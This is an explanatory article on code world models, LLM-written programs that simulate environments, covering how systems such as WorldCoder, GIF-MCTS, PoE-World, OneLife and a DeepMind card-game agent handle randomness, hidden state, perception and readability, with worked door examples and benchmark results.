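# Randomness, hidden state and neural components in world models written as code

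## What a code world model is and what it handles badly

A code world model is a computer program that predicts what an environment will do next. It takes the environment's current state and an action, and returns the next state or a probability distribution over possible next states. In most current work, a large language model writes the program, usually in Python, from a description of the environment, records of what happened in it, or both. A planner then runs the program many times to try out actions before acting in the environment itself. A common planner is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores mostly the promising branches.

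The better-known kind of world model is a neural network trained on large amounts of experience, which stores its knowledge in numerical weights. A language model can also serve as a world model by reading a state and an action and writing out what follows. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this from the approach covered here, in which the language model writes the simulator and ordinary code does the simulating. One reason to prefer code is speed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that calling a language model at every step is very slow, and a planner may need thousands of steps to choose one action.

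The name has another use. The "Code World Model" of *CWM* (2025) is a 32-billion-parameter neural network that models how code behaves, trained partly on records of running Python programs. Here, the name refers to world models that are written as code.

### The transition function and its tests

The core of such a program is the transition function, the part that computes the next state from the current state and action. For a room with one door it might look like this:

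```python
def transition(state, action):
    new = deepcopy(state)
    door = new["door"]
    if action == "push" and next_to(new["agent"], door):
        if not door["locked"]:
            door["open"] = True
    return new
```

The state is symbolic, meaning it consists of named facts with definite values, such as whether the door is open. A person can read the function and see how doors behave in the model.

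The first draft is often wrong, so the surrounding software tests it against a log of past experience. Each entry in the log holds a state, an action and the state that followed. The software runs the function on the recorded state and action, then compares the result with the state that followed. If the draft lacks the line about the lock, it fails the test for a recorded push on a locked door, because it returns an open door when the door actually stayed closed. The software sends the program and the failed case back to the language model, which rewrites the code. This cycle repeats until every test passes or the budget for calls runs out.

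Two groups developed this loop independently in 2024. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an agent that starts with a few random actions, writes a program to explain them, and then keeps acting and repairing the program. The agent represents each state as a set of objects with fields. A door, for example, has one field for whether it is open and another for whether it is locked. WorldCoder accepts a program only if it reproduces every transition and reward in the log. The program must also be optimistic, meaning that it predicts some sequence of actions will reach a reward. When several programs fit the little data available, this condition favours one that gives the agent something to try, and the attempt supplies new data if the program was wrong. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent built a working model within its first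 50 actions. This cost about $15 in language-model calls, and the agent could then plan and act without further calls. Deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes.

In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) worked from a written description of each environment and a fixed log of typically ten recorded episodes. Their method, GIF-MCTS, applies tree search to writing the program as well as to using it later. Every node in the tree is a candidate program. From a node, the search can prompt the language model to *generate* a new continuation of the code, to *improve* a program that runs but mispredicts (with one failed transition as evidence), or to *fix* a program that crashes. The score that guides the search is the fraction of transitions the program predicts correctly, with equal weight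 on the next state, the reward and the signal that the episode has ended.

With GPT-4 Turbo writing the programs, GIF-MCTS reached an average accuracy of 0.91 on environments with discrete actions and 0.40 on those with continuous actions, many of which simulate jointed bodies. Dainese and colleagues also measured how well a planner did with each program, on a scale where 0 is random action and 1 is the same planner with the true environment. Those scores were lower, at 0.81 and 0.26. The gap was larger in a simplified monster-fighting game, where a program with accuracy 0.71 scored 0.31 and a perfect program scored 1.00. The researchers trace much of the gap to the ends of episodes, which are rare in the log but carry the reward. Errors there can ruin a plan while barely lowering the average accuracy over transitions. A later system, *Agent2World* (2025), raised the overall planning score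 on the same benchmark by 0.132 over GIF-MCTS, although next-state accuracy on the discrete environments barely differed between methods (0.917 against 0.914).

### How exact these programs are, and where synthesis fails

In a deterministic world, a correct program predicts every state exactly, however many steps ahead. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, gave a small language model (7 billion parameters) the written rules of three simple worlds and had it write each one as code. In all 24 simulated runs of 20 steps, the code matched hand-written originals in every field at every step. When the same language model predicted each next state directly, it completed none of the 24 runs without error. Most of the difference arises because a direct predictor can make a new mistake at every step, while a program's mistakes are all introduced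 when the language model writes it. If a predictor errs independently on a fraction ε of steps, its probability of completing t steps without error is (1 − ε)^t, so an error rate of 5% leaves only 36% of 20-step runs error-free.

Schwoebel and colleagues generated worlds with 4 to 16 interacting rules and had the 7-billion-parameter model write each world as a single function. Its accuracy on test cases fell from 1.00 with 4 rules to 0.53 with 8, 0.25 with 12 and 0.15 with 16. Each figure comes from only three attempts, but the decline is clear.

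The limit near eight rules applies to a small model writing everything in one go, and is weak evidence about larger models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), a coding agent wrote a model of each game, replayed the game's log through the model, repaired every mismatch and planned with the result. With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games. Two months later, Rodionov's follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), reported that a version with GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level of all 25. It is less clear how much the code world model contributed to the newer result, because at the highest effort setting an agent that kept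 its theory of the game in plain text also completed every level. However, the agent with the replay-tested program scored higher and completed every level at lower effort too.

A model that passes every test may also be missing an important rule. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied a board game with a tiebreak rule that decides 2.5% of games between random players and about half of games between competent ones. If a rule comes into play in a fraction r of random games, the probability that N recorded games all miss it is (1 − r)^N, which for this rule is 60% with 20 games and 8% with 100. A planner using a model that lacked the tiebreak but passed all its tests won 40.4% of games against a planner with the true rules, compared with 49.5% in an even match.

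More data of the same kind may not help. When Schwoebel and colleagues withheld the rules and supplied only recorded transitions, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and language models of 20 and 30 billion parameters did no better. They attribute this to identifiability, or whether the data determine a single value for a model's parameters or leave many that fit equally well. Random actions seldom produced situations in which one of the rules would have a visible effect. In a separate test with 108 candidate rules, a procedure that chose informative actions found the right rule in 11.2 steps on average, while random actions never identified it in two of the five cases. An ARC-AGI-3 agent also chooses its own actions, which may be part of why it can recover rules it wasn't given.

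### A door that sticks

All of this assumes that the same push on the same door always has the same result. If the door is stiff and a push opens it 80% of the time, the environment is stochastic, meaning that outcomes vary by chance even when the full state and the action are the same.

The function above always predicts success. It passes 20 independent tests with probability 0.8^20, about 1%, so the loop will almost certainly reject it. A deterministic function returns only one next state for each state and action, and the log holds two different next states for the same push. No repair can make the function match both, so WorldCoder, which requires a program to fit all the data, fails in a noisy world. A language model told to fix the failures may well attribute them to something irrelevant, such as the exact square where the agent stood.

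Choosing the program that passes the most tests does not solve the problem, because exact matching ranks the wrong program above the right one. The always-open program passes 80% of tests on average. A program that draws its outcome at random with exactly the right odds passes only 68% on average, since it matches the log only when both are open (0.8 × 0.8) or both are closed (0.2 × 0.2). Dainese and colleagues anticipated this problem and restricted their method to deterministic, fully observable environments, since otherwise "there is no set result for a given input".

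The usual fix is to score a program by its likelihood, the probability it gives to what actually happened. The likelihood of a log is the product of the probabilities of its entries, so a single failed push gives the always-open program a likelihood of zero, no matter how many other pushes succeeded. If a program instead opens the door with probability p, its likelihood for 16 successes and 4 failures is p^16 × (1 − p)^4. This is about 47 times higher at p = 0.8 than at p = 0.5, but only 1.7 times higher than at p = 0.7. Twenty pushes are enough to show that the door is unreliable, but not to estimate p precisely.

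Coding a random process from a description is much easier than discovering the process. Schwoebel and colleagues described a queue in which a customer arrives with probability 0.3 and asked for a program. Two thirds of the attempts passed their checks, and the accepted programs matched the stated distribution to within 1.2 percentage points. The researchers made the programs testable by storing the random number generator's seed in the state, so that a given seed always produces the same outcome. This isn't possible with a real object such as a door, which has no seed to record.

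Chance may also make a situation harder to formalise from a description. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, write models of nine small games. Of the 135 programs, 134 ran correctly, but only 28 had the same structure as the reference version. Agreement was lower for games with a larger share of random transitions, but they call this link a hypothesis because they had only nine games and six candidate explanations. The comparison also penalises some harmless differences, such as splitting one state into two.

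### A door with a hidden counter

Now suppose the latch releases on every third push, and a spring then pulls the door shut. This door is deterministic, but the count of pushes is hidden state, meaning that it affects what happens next and does not appear in the observation.

A model without a counter treats the door, which opens on every third push, as random, and fitting it by likelihood alone gives an opening probability of 1/3 per push. That model assigns a log of 30 pushes a probability of about five in a billion, while a program with a counter, started at the right value, assigns it a probability of 1. The difference also affects planning, because the random model gives a 1 − (2/3)^3, or 70%, chance that three pushes will open the door, when the true figure is 100%. The counter doesn't appear in the log, so the language model has to propose it.

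The standard mathematical model of acting under these conditions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a set of observations and an observation function O(o | s′, a), which gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′. Djaffal and colleagues use the multiplayer version, the partially observable stochastic game, in which each player has its own actions and observations.

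An agent in a POMDP cannot look up the state, so it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states given what it has seen and done so far. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum applies the transition function to the old belief, and the factor in front reduces the weight of states that fit badly with the new observation. Suppose an agent arrives at the door without knowing how many times it has been pushed since it last opened. The count is 0, 1 or 2, with probability 1/3 each. If the agent pushes and the door stays shut, the previous count can't have been 2, so the count is now 1 or 2 with equal probability. After a second failure the count must be 2, and the next push is certain to work. The two failures have raised the agent's estimated chance of success from 1/3 to 1, whereas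 a model with a fixed one-in-three chance would still predict 1/3.

Tests on transitions do not check any of this. Aguilar Martín proves that a log of states, actions and next states contains no information about the rule for what a player can see. In an example using a version of tic-tac-toe that hides part of the board, a language model that was not given the hiding rule wrote a program with perfect transition accuracy. The program returned the correct observation in only 2% of sampled cases, and the correct set of possible hidden states in 18%. The log in that example contained the full state. A robot's log would contain only observations, so even the transition function could not be tested directly.

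### A door in front of a camera

In both door examples so far, somebody had already filled in a field recording whether the door was open or closed. A robot has a camera instead, and even a modest 640 by 480 colour image contains 921,600 numbers. The transition function uses none of these values, only the fact that the door is closed.

The early systems did not address this problem. Tang and colleagues state that their system needs symbolic, discrete states, and suggest using pretrained object detectors to extract them from images. Dainese and colleagues point out that an environment defined by images may have no written description of variables to turn into a function. Schwoebel and colleagues limit their claims to worlds whose state a person can write down. Even the ARC-AGI-3 agents get an easy version of the task, since they receive frames as exact grids of characters, which a program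 can reproduce character by character, unlike a photograph.

Recognition errors also compound. If a detector identifies each of ten independent facts correctly 95% of the time, it gets the whole state right about 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, even a flawless transition function starts from an incorrect state.

Detector errors can also look like randomness in the world. Suppose the detector reports one in five newly opened doors as still closed. A perfectly reliable door then leaves a log in which pushes work 80% of the time, the same rate as the stiff door. The stiff door needs a probability in the model, the counter needs a new variable, and the camera needs a better detector, but success rates alone aren't enough to tell which repair is needed. Someone who thought to check the order of successes and failures would find the counter, and a second photograph might reveal the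 detector's error.

### Possible responses, and what they do to readability

There are broadly three ways to address what code world models handle badly. The program can use explicit probabilities and return a distribution over outcomes, which is then scored by likelihood instead of exact match. It can include code that uses past observations to infer either a probability distribution over hidden states or a set of possible ones. Or it can use a neural component for part of the prediction, either a trained network or a call to a language or vision-language model. Many designs combine these approaches.

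Two more terms are useful for describing neural components: interface and residual. The interface is the point where the code and the neural component exchange values. For the camera, it could be a function `is_closed(image)` that returns true or false; elsewhere it could carry a number, a distribution or a passage of text. A narrow interface is easier to check, because a person can compare one true-or-false answer with the picture. The residual is what the readable part of a model fails to predict, and the term is also used for the component added to predict it. If the code predicts that a push swings the door by 30 degrees and the measured swing is 33 degrees, the residual is 3 degrees. A network trained to supply the missing 3 degrees will improve the forecast but may not help anyone understand why the door swung further.

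People often give readability as the reason for using code. Readability covers three properties, and a program can have one without the others.

- **Tracing.** A person can follow a prediction back to the lines that produced it. In the function above, an open door leads back to one assignment and the conditions around it. With a neural component, the trail ends at the call.
- **Names.** Variables mean what they say. A parameter called `p_stick` ought to hold the chance that the door sticks. If the data came through the faulty detector, the fitted value is partly the detector's error rate, and the code gives no sign of it.
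- **Edits.** A change has the effect a reader expects. After someone oils the hinge, raising the chance of opening from 0.8 to 0.95 should raise the predicted rate to 0.95 and leave everything else alone. If a trained correction runs after that line, it will go on correcting for the old door.

Writing a world model as code does not guarantee any of these properties. A program that stored the whole log as a table of special cases would be fully traceable, but editing one entry would change only the prediction for that case.

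## Combining many small programs to predict noisy games: PoE-World and OneLife

A single program that has to reproduce every transition in a log fails as soon as the log contains noise, and it gets harder to write as the number of rules grows. To address both problems, *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write hundreds of small programs and then combines their predictions. One program might cover what happens when the player in a video game touches a ladder, and another what happens when the player jumps from a platform. PoE-World stands for "products of programmatic experts", where each expert is one of these small programs.

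The researchers tested the system on two Atari games. Pong is a simple table-tennis game. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, the player climbs ladders, crosses a rope and avoids a skull to reach a key. The game is notoriously hard for reinforcement learning because the first reward comes only after a hundred or more correct actions.

### Multiplying predictions

Each expert assigns a probability to every possible next observation. PoE-World raises each probability to the power of the expert's weight, multiplies the results across experts, and rescales them to sum to 1:

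p(o′ | h) ∝ Π_i p_i(o′ | h)^θ_i

Here o′ is the next observation, h is the history of observations and actions, p_i is the prediction of expert i, and θ_i is its weight. A weight of 0 removes an expert, since any positive number to the power 0 is 1.

Suppose two laws predict where a monster will go. The first has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5.

| | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
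| First law | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second law | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Second law to the power 0.5 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.447 |
| First law × line above | 0.443 | 0.126 | 0.045 |
| Rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The second law gives "left" and "stay" the same probability, so left is still 3.5 times as likely as staying. But it makes moving right less likely, which raises the probability of left to 0.72, higher than either law gives by itself. A weighted average of the two laws would give left only 0.60.

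Rescaling requires summing over every possible outcome, and a game has too many possible frames for that. PoE-World therefore treats each attribute of each object, such as the player's horizontal velocity, as independent of the others once the history is known, and rescales one attribute at a time. This loses any link between attributes that change together.

### Turning ordinary code into probabilities

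The experts are mostly plain deterministic Python. PoE-World shows GPT-4o a few frames of play and asks for possible causes of each change, such as "players that touch a ladder set their vertical velocity to −4". A second prompt turns each cause into a function. One expert for Montezuma's Revenge, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```python
def alter_player_objects(objects, action):
    if action == "FIRE":
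        for player in objects.of_type("player"):
            for platform in objects.of_type("platform"):
                if player.touches(platform):
                    player.velocity_y = RandomValues([-6])
                    break
    return objects
```

The surrounding software turns this output into a distribution that peaks at −6 for the player's vertical velocity and spreads a little probability over all the other values. Any attribute the function doesn't set gets a uniform distribution, and if the condition fails, every attribute does. A uniform distribution raised to any power is still uniform, so an expert has no effect on attributes it doesn't set.

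The added noise is necessary because the experts' probabilities are multiplied, so if one expert gave an outcome a probability of exactly zero, the combined probability would be zero whatever the others predicted. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that asking the language model for simple deterministic programs worked much better than asking for probabilistic ones, presumably because simple deterministic code is far more common in training data.

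The weights then determine how random the combined prediction is. For example, the stiff door opens on 80% of pushes, but an expert might predict that a push always opens it. If the added noise turns this prediction into 0.98 for open and 0.02 for closed, the odds of opening are 49 to 1. A weight of θ changes them to 49^θ to 1. At θ = 0.36 the odds are about 4 to 1, which matches the correct 80%. So a deterministic rule and one fitted weight can describe an unreliable door without anyone writing the probability into the code.

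PoE-World fits the weights by maximising the likelihood of the recorded play. This is much easier than searching for a correct program, because the log-likelihood is a concave function of the weights and an optimiser can't get stuck at a local peak. It uses L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based method that suits small datasets with few parameters, and adds a penalty on large weights. The system then deletes every expert with a weight below 0.01, and repeats the whole process when new observations arrive.

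This lets PoE-World handle bad code in a way that WorldCoder can't. WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge included an ability to fire bullets, which does not exist in the game. Someone has to find and remove such an error from a single program, whereas in a product of programs the invented rule's weight falls towards zero because it predicts badly.

### Ruling out impossible frames

Even good experts can produce an impossible scene when each one predicts a separate velocity. The model of Montezuma's Revenge approximates a fall with a generic downward path, so it can leave the player's feet sunk into the floor. To prevent this, the language model also writes hard constraints, functions that check whether a predicted frame is physically possible. The system discards a constraint if the recorded frames contradict it or if it explains less than 1% of them.

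PoE-World kept four constraints for Montezuma's Revenge. The player's feet should line up with the top of a platform or conveyor belt, and the body should line up with the centre of a ladder or rope. PoE-World joins the constraints with "or", so a frame keeps its probability if it satisfies at least one and gets zero otherwise. Joining them with "and" would be too strict for this game, because a player climbing down a ladder overlaps the platform attached to it. The researchers expect "and" to suit the real world better.

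With the constraints, the agent reached its goal in 5 of 9 tries, compared with 2 of 9 without them. On a modified version of the game, it succeeded in 4 of 9 tries with the constraints and 2 of 9 without. The constraints barely changed the accuracy of single predictions (0.31 against 0.30), which suggests that they help by keeping long simulated sequences from becoming nonsensical. The evidence is weak, though, because a split at least as favourable as 5 against 2 would occur about one time in six even if the constraints made no difference.

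### Using the history instead of hidden variables

The formula conditions on the whole history, h, whereas a POMDP would use a hidden state. The two are mathematically equivalent, since the agent can infer a hidden state only from the history. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose the history because it keeps the experts separate.

Their example is a player who dies after falling too far. A model with hidden state might add a variable for how long the player has been falling. Every expert takes the state as input, so the new variable changes the input of all of them, and some need rewriting. If the experts take the history as input instead, the one that predicts death can count the falling frames, and the others stay as they are. Similarly, an expert for the door that opens on every third push could count the pushes since it last opened.

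In Montezuma's Revenge, the player's position in a single frame doesn't reveal whether a jump has just begun or is about to end. One expert handles this by predicting seven successive vertical velocities from the moment the player presses the button: −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9. PoE-World treats such an expert as a product of single-frame predictions, so the expert fits into the same formula.

This choice makes the model harder to read. The count of pushes exists only inside one expert's calculation, so if three experts need it, each has to compute it separately. The model also has no explicit belief that a person could inspect, such as a count that is equally likely to be 1 or 2. It is unclear how much hidden state the method can handle, because the last few frames in Pong and Montezuma's Revenge reveal most of what a single frame hides, and the paper includes no experiment that isolates hidden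 state.

### Results on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

PoE-World gets its input from OCAtari, a tool that reads the game's memory rather than the screen and returns a list of objects with their types, positions and velocities. OCAtari missed some objects and misplaced the outlines of others, so the researchers corrected it by hand for both games. They say the need for such patches made testing the full set of Atari games infeasible. The results therefore assume object detection accurate enough for a rule like "if the player touches the ladder" to be true at the right moment.

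For each game, the system started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, and the agent could then take up to 3,000 further steps. The demonstration for Montezuma's Revenge showed ladders, ropes and jumps but never earned a point. The researchers also built a harder version of each game by rearranging familiar objects. The harder Pong has three balls and three opponents, and the harder Montezuma's Revenge has extra ladders and skulls. PPO, in the table below, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

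| Method | Pong | Pong, altered | Montezuma | Montezuma, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder, same planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | +17.0 | +1.3 | 0 | 0 |

A Pong score is the difference in points when one side reaches 21, so PoE-World still lost by about 21 to 9. The Montezuma result is more impressive because a score of 100 means that the agent collected the key, which PPO failed to do even after 20 million steps. The agent succeeded in only 5 of 9 tries, but its score is still 100 because the researchers ran the planner three times from each starting model and counted the repeats as part of training.

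The model was far from exact. On random frames of Montezuma's Revenge, it predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. For single attributes of moving objects, the figures were 76% and 58%. With so many errors, a plan of a hundred actions fixed in advance would fail. PoE-World's planner instead plans a route between contacts, such as from a platform to a ladder, and then searches for the button presses one stretch at a time, replanning as it goes. When a stretch is impossible in the real game, the agent updates the model and looks for another route. The planner therefore partly explains how the agent got the key, although WorldCoder had the same planner and never scored.

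### OneLife: laws with conditions attached

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applies the weighted product to a game with many more kinds of rules. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, and fights zombies and skeletons that move partly at random. The researchers rebuilt it as Crafter-OO, which exposes the game's complete state as a structured record with over a hundred entries. Because no state is hidden, OneLife tests only how to handle chance.

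The system learns from one episode of play with no score and no goals. A language model explores the game, with instructions to trigger as many of its mechanics as it can. It survives for about 400 steps on average, compared with 100 for random actions. For each step, software lists what changed, and a language model writes laws to explain each change.

A law has a precondition, which is a true-or-false test of the state and action, and an effect, which sets new values or lists several possible values for a few variables. For example, the law for mining stone applies if the player uses the "do" action while facing stone and carrying a pickaxe. It then adds one stone to the inventory and changes the tile on the map. Khan and colleagues call a law active when its precondition holds. OneLife predicts each variable with a weighted product, as in PoE-World, using only the active laws that set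 that variable.

Fitting likewise adjusts only the weights of active laws. Suppose that in one step the player moves right and a zombie moves left. The laws for player movement and zombie movement are active, and the law for inventory changes is not, so the step changes only the first two laws' weights. Khan and colleagues call this routing credit to the relevant laws, and contrast it with PoE-World, where they say irrelevant experts add uniform predictions and make the result noisy.

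That criticism doesn't quite follow from the mathematics. The rate at which the log-likelihood of an observed value v* changes with an expert's weight is

log p_i(v*) − Σ_v p(v) log p_i(v)

The first term is the log-probability that the expert gave to what happened, and the second is the expert's average log-probability over the outcomes predicted by the whole model. For a uniform expert, the two terms are equal and the difference is zero. An inapplicable expert in PoE-World therefore affects neither the prediction nor the fitting, as long as it really is uniform. Routing saves a lot of computation when hundreds of laws are inactive, but both methods should give the same weights. If their results differ, the cause is probably another detail, such as the penalty on large weights or the handling of laws whose conditions fail.

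### Results on Crafter-OO

The results differed. In the main test, each model had to pick the most probable next state from a set of 7 to 11, only one of which was true. Each false state broke a rule, for instance because a zombie teleported or a crafting action produced the wrong item. In a second test, the model generated a next state, and the score was the number of edits needed to turn it into the true one.

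| Model | True state ranked first | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's fitting | 10.8% | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no fitting | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 8.8 |

OneLife is the best of these at recognising the true state, and it beat the version with PoE-World's fitting in 16 of 23 scenarios. But it still picked a false state more than four times out of five. WorldCoder's score of zero is unsurprising, because it makes a single exact prediction and some creature usually moves at random. Fitted weights did not improve the generation of states (8.8 edits against 8.5).

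PoE-World's prompts for writing laws are specific to Atari, so for the comparison Khan and colleagues combined its fitting method with OneLife's exploration and laws. This combination scored lower with fitted weights than without fitting (10.8% against 13.0%), which may reflect how the method was adapted more than the quality of the original system.

The ranking test's difficulty is also unclear. The paper's main text describes a false state as the true *next* state with one rule broken, but the example code in its appendix breaks a rule in the *current* state. The second method leaves everything else unchanged, so a model that expects little to change could reasonably prefer the false state.

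Khan and colleagues also tested whether OneLife's model could choose between plans. They wrote a good plan and a bad one for each of three scenarios. In the zombie scenario, for example, the good plan was to make a sword before fighting, and the bad one was to attack at once. The plans averaged about 18 steps, and some exceeded 30. The model ranked all three pairs correctly, though it overrated the bad zombie plan, predicting a reward of 1.67 when the true value was 1.0. Guessing would rank all three pairs correctly one time in eight. A planner that searches through thousands of plans is also much more likely to find one that exploits an error in the model.

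Both systems model randomness only over discrete values, as *CASSANDRA* (2026) points out. Khan and colleagues say their method would extend to continuous quantities, because fitting needs only the probability of the observed outcome, but they have not implemented this.

### Later comparisons with single programs

Piriyakulkij and colleagues argue that writing one program for a whole Atari game is intractable. Their evidence came from GPT-4o, and results from newer models have weakened their argument. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a complete simulator for Montezuma's Revenge in a single pass. The prompt contained selected informative transitions and a "skill file" describing the game's objects, actions and layout.

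Their measure, next-state prediction (NSP), checks whether the player ends at exactly the same pixel position in the world model and the real game after one button is held down for 8 frames from the same starting point. For the actions the planner chose, Mind-Studio scored 48.7% and PoE-World 0.3%.

Much of this gap arises because errors in each frame compound. If errors were independent, a model would need about 91% accuracy per frame to score 48.7% over 8 frames, while a model with 48% accuracy per frame would score 0.3%. The per-frame accuracies are a better guide to the difference in quality.

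The comparison has other limitations. Some of Mind-Studio's accuracy comes from the skill file, which gave the language model the game's fixed layout, including the coordinates of the walls. Without the file, its single-step accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Dong and colleagues also replaced PoE-World's planner, which did not finish in the time allowed, with a language model that reads the predictions. With that planner, both systems reached 5 of 8 subgoals in the game, so the more accurate predictions did not improve play.

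The headline figure also depends on which language model plans the moves. With four other planners, PoE-World scored between 7% and 13%, and with one of them it beat Mind-Studio by 11% to 0%. On states drawn from random play, Mind-Studio still led by 16% to 5%. It had a clearer advantage on Assault, a shooting game, where it predicted 91% of all candidate actions correctly on average, compared with 36% for PoE-World. However, Mind-Studio's programs are deterministic, and Dong and colleagues name random enemy movement as one reason a move that looks safe in the preview can fail in the game.

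PoE-World also did poorly on simulated robot control. In *VisualPatchWorld*, Bai and Xiong (2026) tested it on four tasks with three language models. It succeeded in 23% to 30% of attempts on average, compared with 22.7% for a program that always predicts no change. WorldCoder did better than PoE-World with all three models, the reverse of the result on Atari. Bai is also an author of *Mind-Studio*, and both papers introduce a rival system, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, a good robot model often needs one correct equation, such as the one that gives an arm's tip position from its joint angles, and weighting the small programs cannot supply that equation if none of them contains it.

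### Whether anyone can read the result

PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, and WorldCoder's fewer than 100. The shorter program is easier to read but makes important mistakes, such as letting the player fly around the map, so length alone doesn't determine which is more useful to a reader.

Each expert is easy to follow on its own, but a prediction of the whole model is harder to trace. To find out why the model predicts that the player will fall, a reader has to collect every expert that sets the player's vertical velocity, check which conditions hold, look up the weights, multiply the distributions and then apply the constraints. Each expert affects only one attribute of one type of object, which narrows the search, but the calculation is still spread over many functions.

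The programs' names are less helpful than they should be for understanding the model. The three sample experts that Piriyakulkij and colleagues print are all named `alter_player_objects`. OneLife's laws have descriptive names, but even an accurate name can mislead readers about the full model. `SkeletonIdleLaw` predicts that skeletons stay where they are, and `SkeletonRandomMovementLaw` predicts that they may move. Both apply to the same skeletons at the same time, and only the fitted weights determine the balance between them. The law for zombies contains no randomness and always moves a zombie one step towards the player, so someone who read only that law would think the move was certain, even though the full model may give it a probability below one.

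Editing is harder still, because a weight is not a probability. In the door example, a weight of 0.36 gives an 80% chance of opening. If somebody oils the hinge and the true chance rises to 95%, the correct weight becomes about 0.76, which a reader could not work out without knowing how much noise the software adds. The weights can also be unidentifiable. If the language model writes the same rule twice, the data determine only the sum of the two weights, so 0.3 and 0.06 fit exactly as well as 0.18 and 0.18. The effect of changing one copy then depends on how the sum was arbitrarily split between them.

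On the other hand, small laws make some mistakes easy to spot. OneLife's law for making a stone pickaxe checks that the player has wood and stone but not that a crafting table is nearby, which the game requires. Its law for recovering health sets the maximum at 20, although Crafter's limit is 9. Someone who knows the game could quickly find and correct both errors by reading the laws, but could not do the same by reading a neural network's weights.

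No study has turned up that tests whether people can predict what a learned world model of this kind will do after reading it, but there is relevant work on simpler programs. The *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) gives a standard measure of how comprehensible a program is: people study it briefly, put it away, and then use it to classify new cases. Learned programs can pass this kind of test. Muggleton and colleagues found in 2018 that people could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but could apply a definition that a learning system had written (recounted in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026).

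Size seems to limit the benefit. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) studied people learning simple two-player games with the help of machine-learned rules. Compared with learning without the rules, people played better when the rules fitted what the paper calls a cognitive window, and worse when they did not. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) relates this window to working memory: a learned theory does harm when understanding it requires a search too large to hold in mind. A 4,000-line model is surely too large to memorise, but a programmer can debug it with the file open, so these experiments set a stricter standard than debugging would.

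A language model could explain the program to the reader instead, but *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that such explanations were not yet enough to teach people a learned strategy. Language models can also stand in for the reader when testing whether a program is understandable. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) asked GPT-4 to explain a program in plain language, then asked a second copy to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. They scored how closely the rebuilt program behaved like the original. For programs that play a strategy game, scores fell when they added lines that did nothing. PoE-World's pruning removes some such padding, but no one has yet applied the test to world models, and a program that a language model can rebuild may still be too hard for a person to understand.

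The closest evidence on edits comes from *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), in which people with a basic understanding of programming improved learned programs by editing them. Those programs controlled an agent and were written in a small special-purpose language. *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (2024) has a study design that would suit world models better. Its participants explained what each part of a generated program did, then worked through its execution on a specific input, with one of two sets of names in the code. The same task with PoE-World's experts would also have to include the weights, because a reader cannot work out the prediction without them.

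## Inferring hidden cards in code: DeepMind's game-playing system

PoE-World and OneLife spread randomness across many small rules, and fitted weights determine how likely each outcome is. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) returns to one program per game and confines the randomness to a single part of it. It also adds code that guesses what a player cannot see, so a planner can handle card games.

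The Google DeepMind group wanted an agent that could play a game soon after reading its rules. The agent starts with a written description of the game and the logs of five games between random players. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model at the time, turns these into a program. A loop like WorldCoder's then tests and repairs the program, with a limit of 500 calls to the model. The researchers used ten games, five that are fully visible and five that hide something from each player. They invented four of them so that the model could not simply recall existing code.

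### Chance as an extra player

The programs follow the interface of OpenSpiel, a public library of games. They have functions for the next state, the legal moves, the rewards, each player's observation, and whose turn it is. A player called "chance" deals the cards and rolls the dice, and every other part of the game is deterministic.

Under this convention, pushing the stiff door leads to a state in which it is chance's turn. Chance then plays "opens" or "sticks", and the log records the move. Each move now determines the next state, so exact matching works again, and a program with one rule for each outcome passes every test. The method requires a log that contains chance's moves. Dice rolls can be seen and logged, but a real door supplies no such moves, just as it has no random seed to record.

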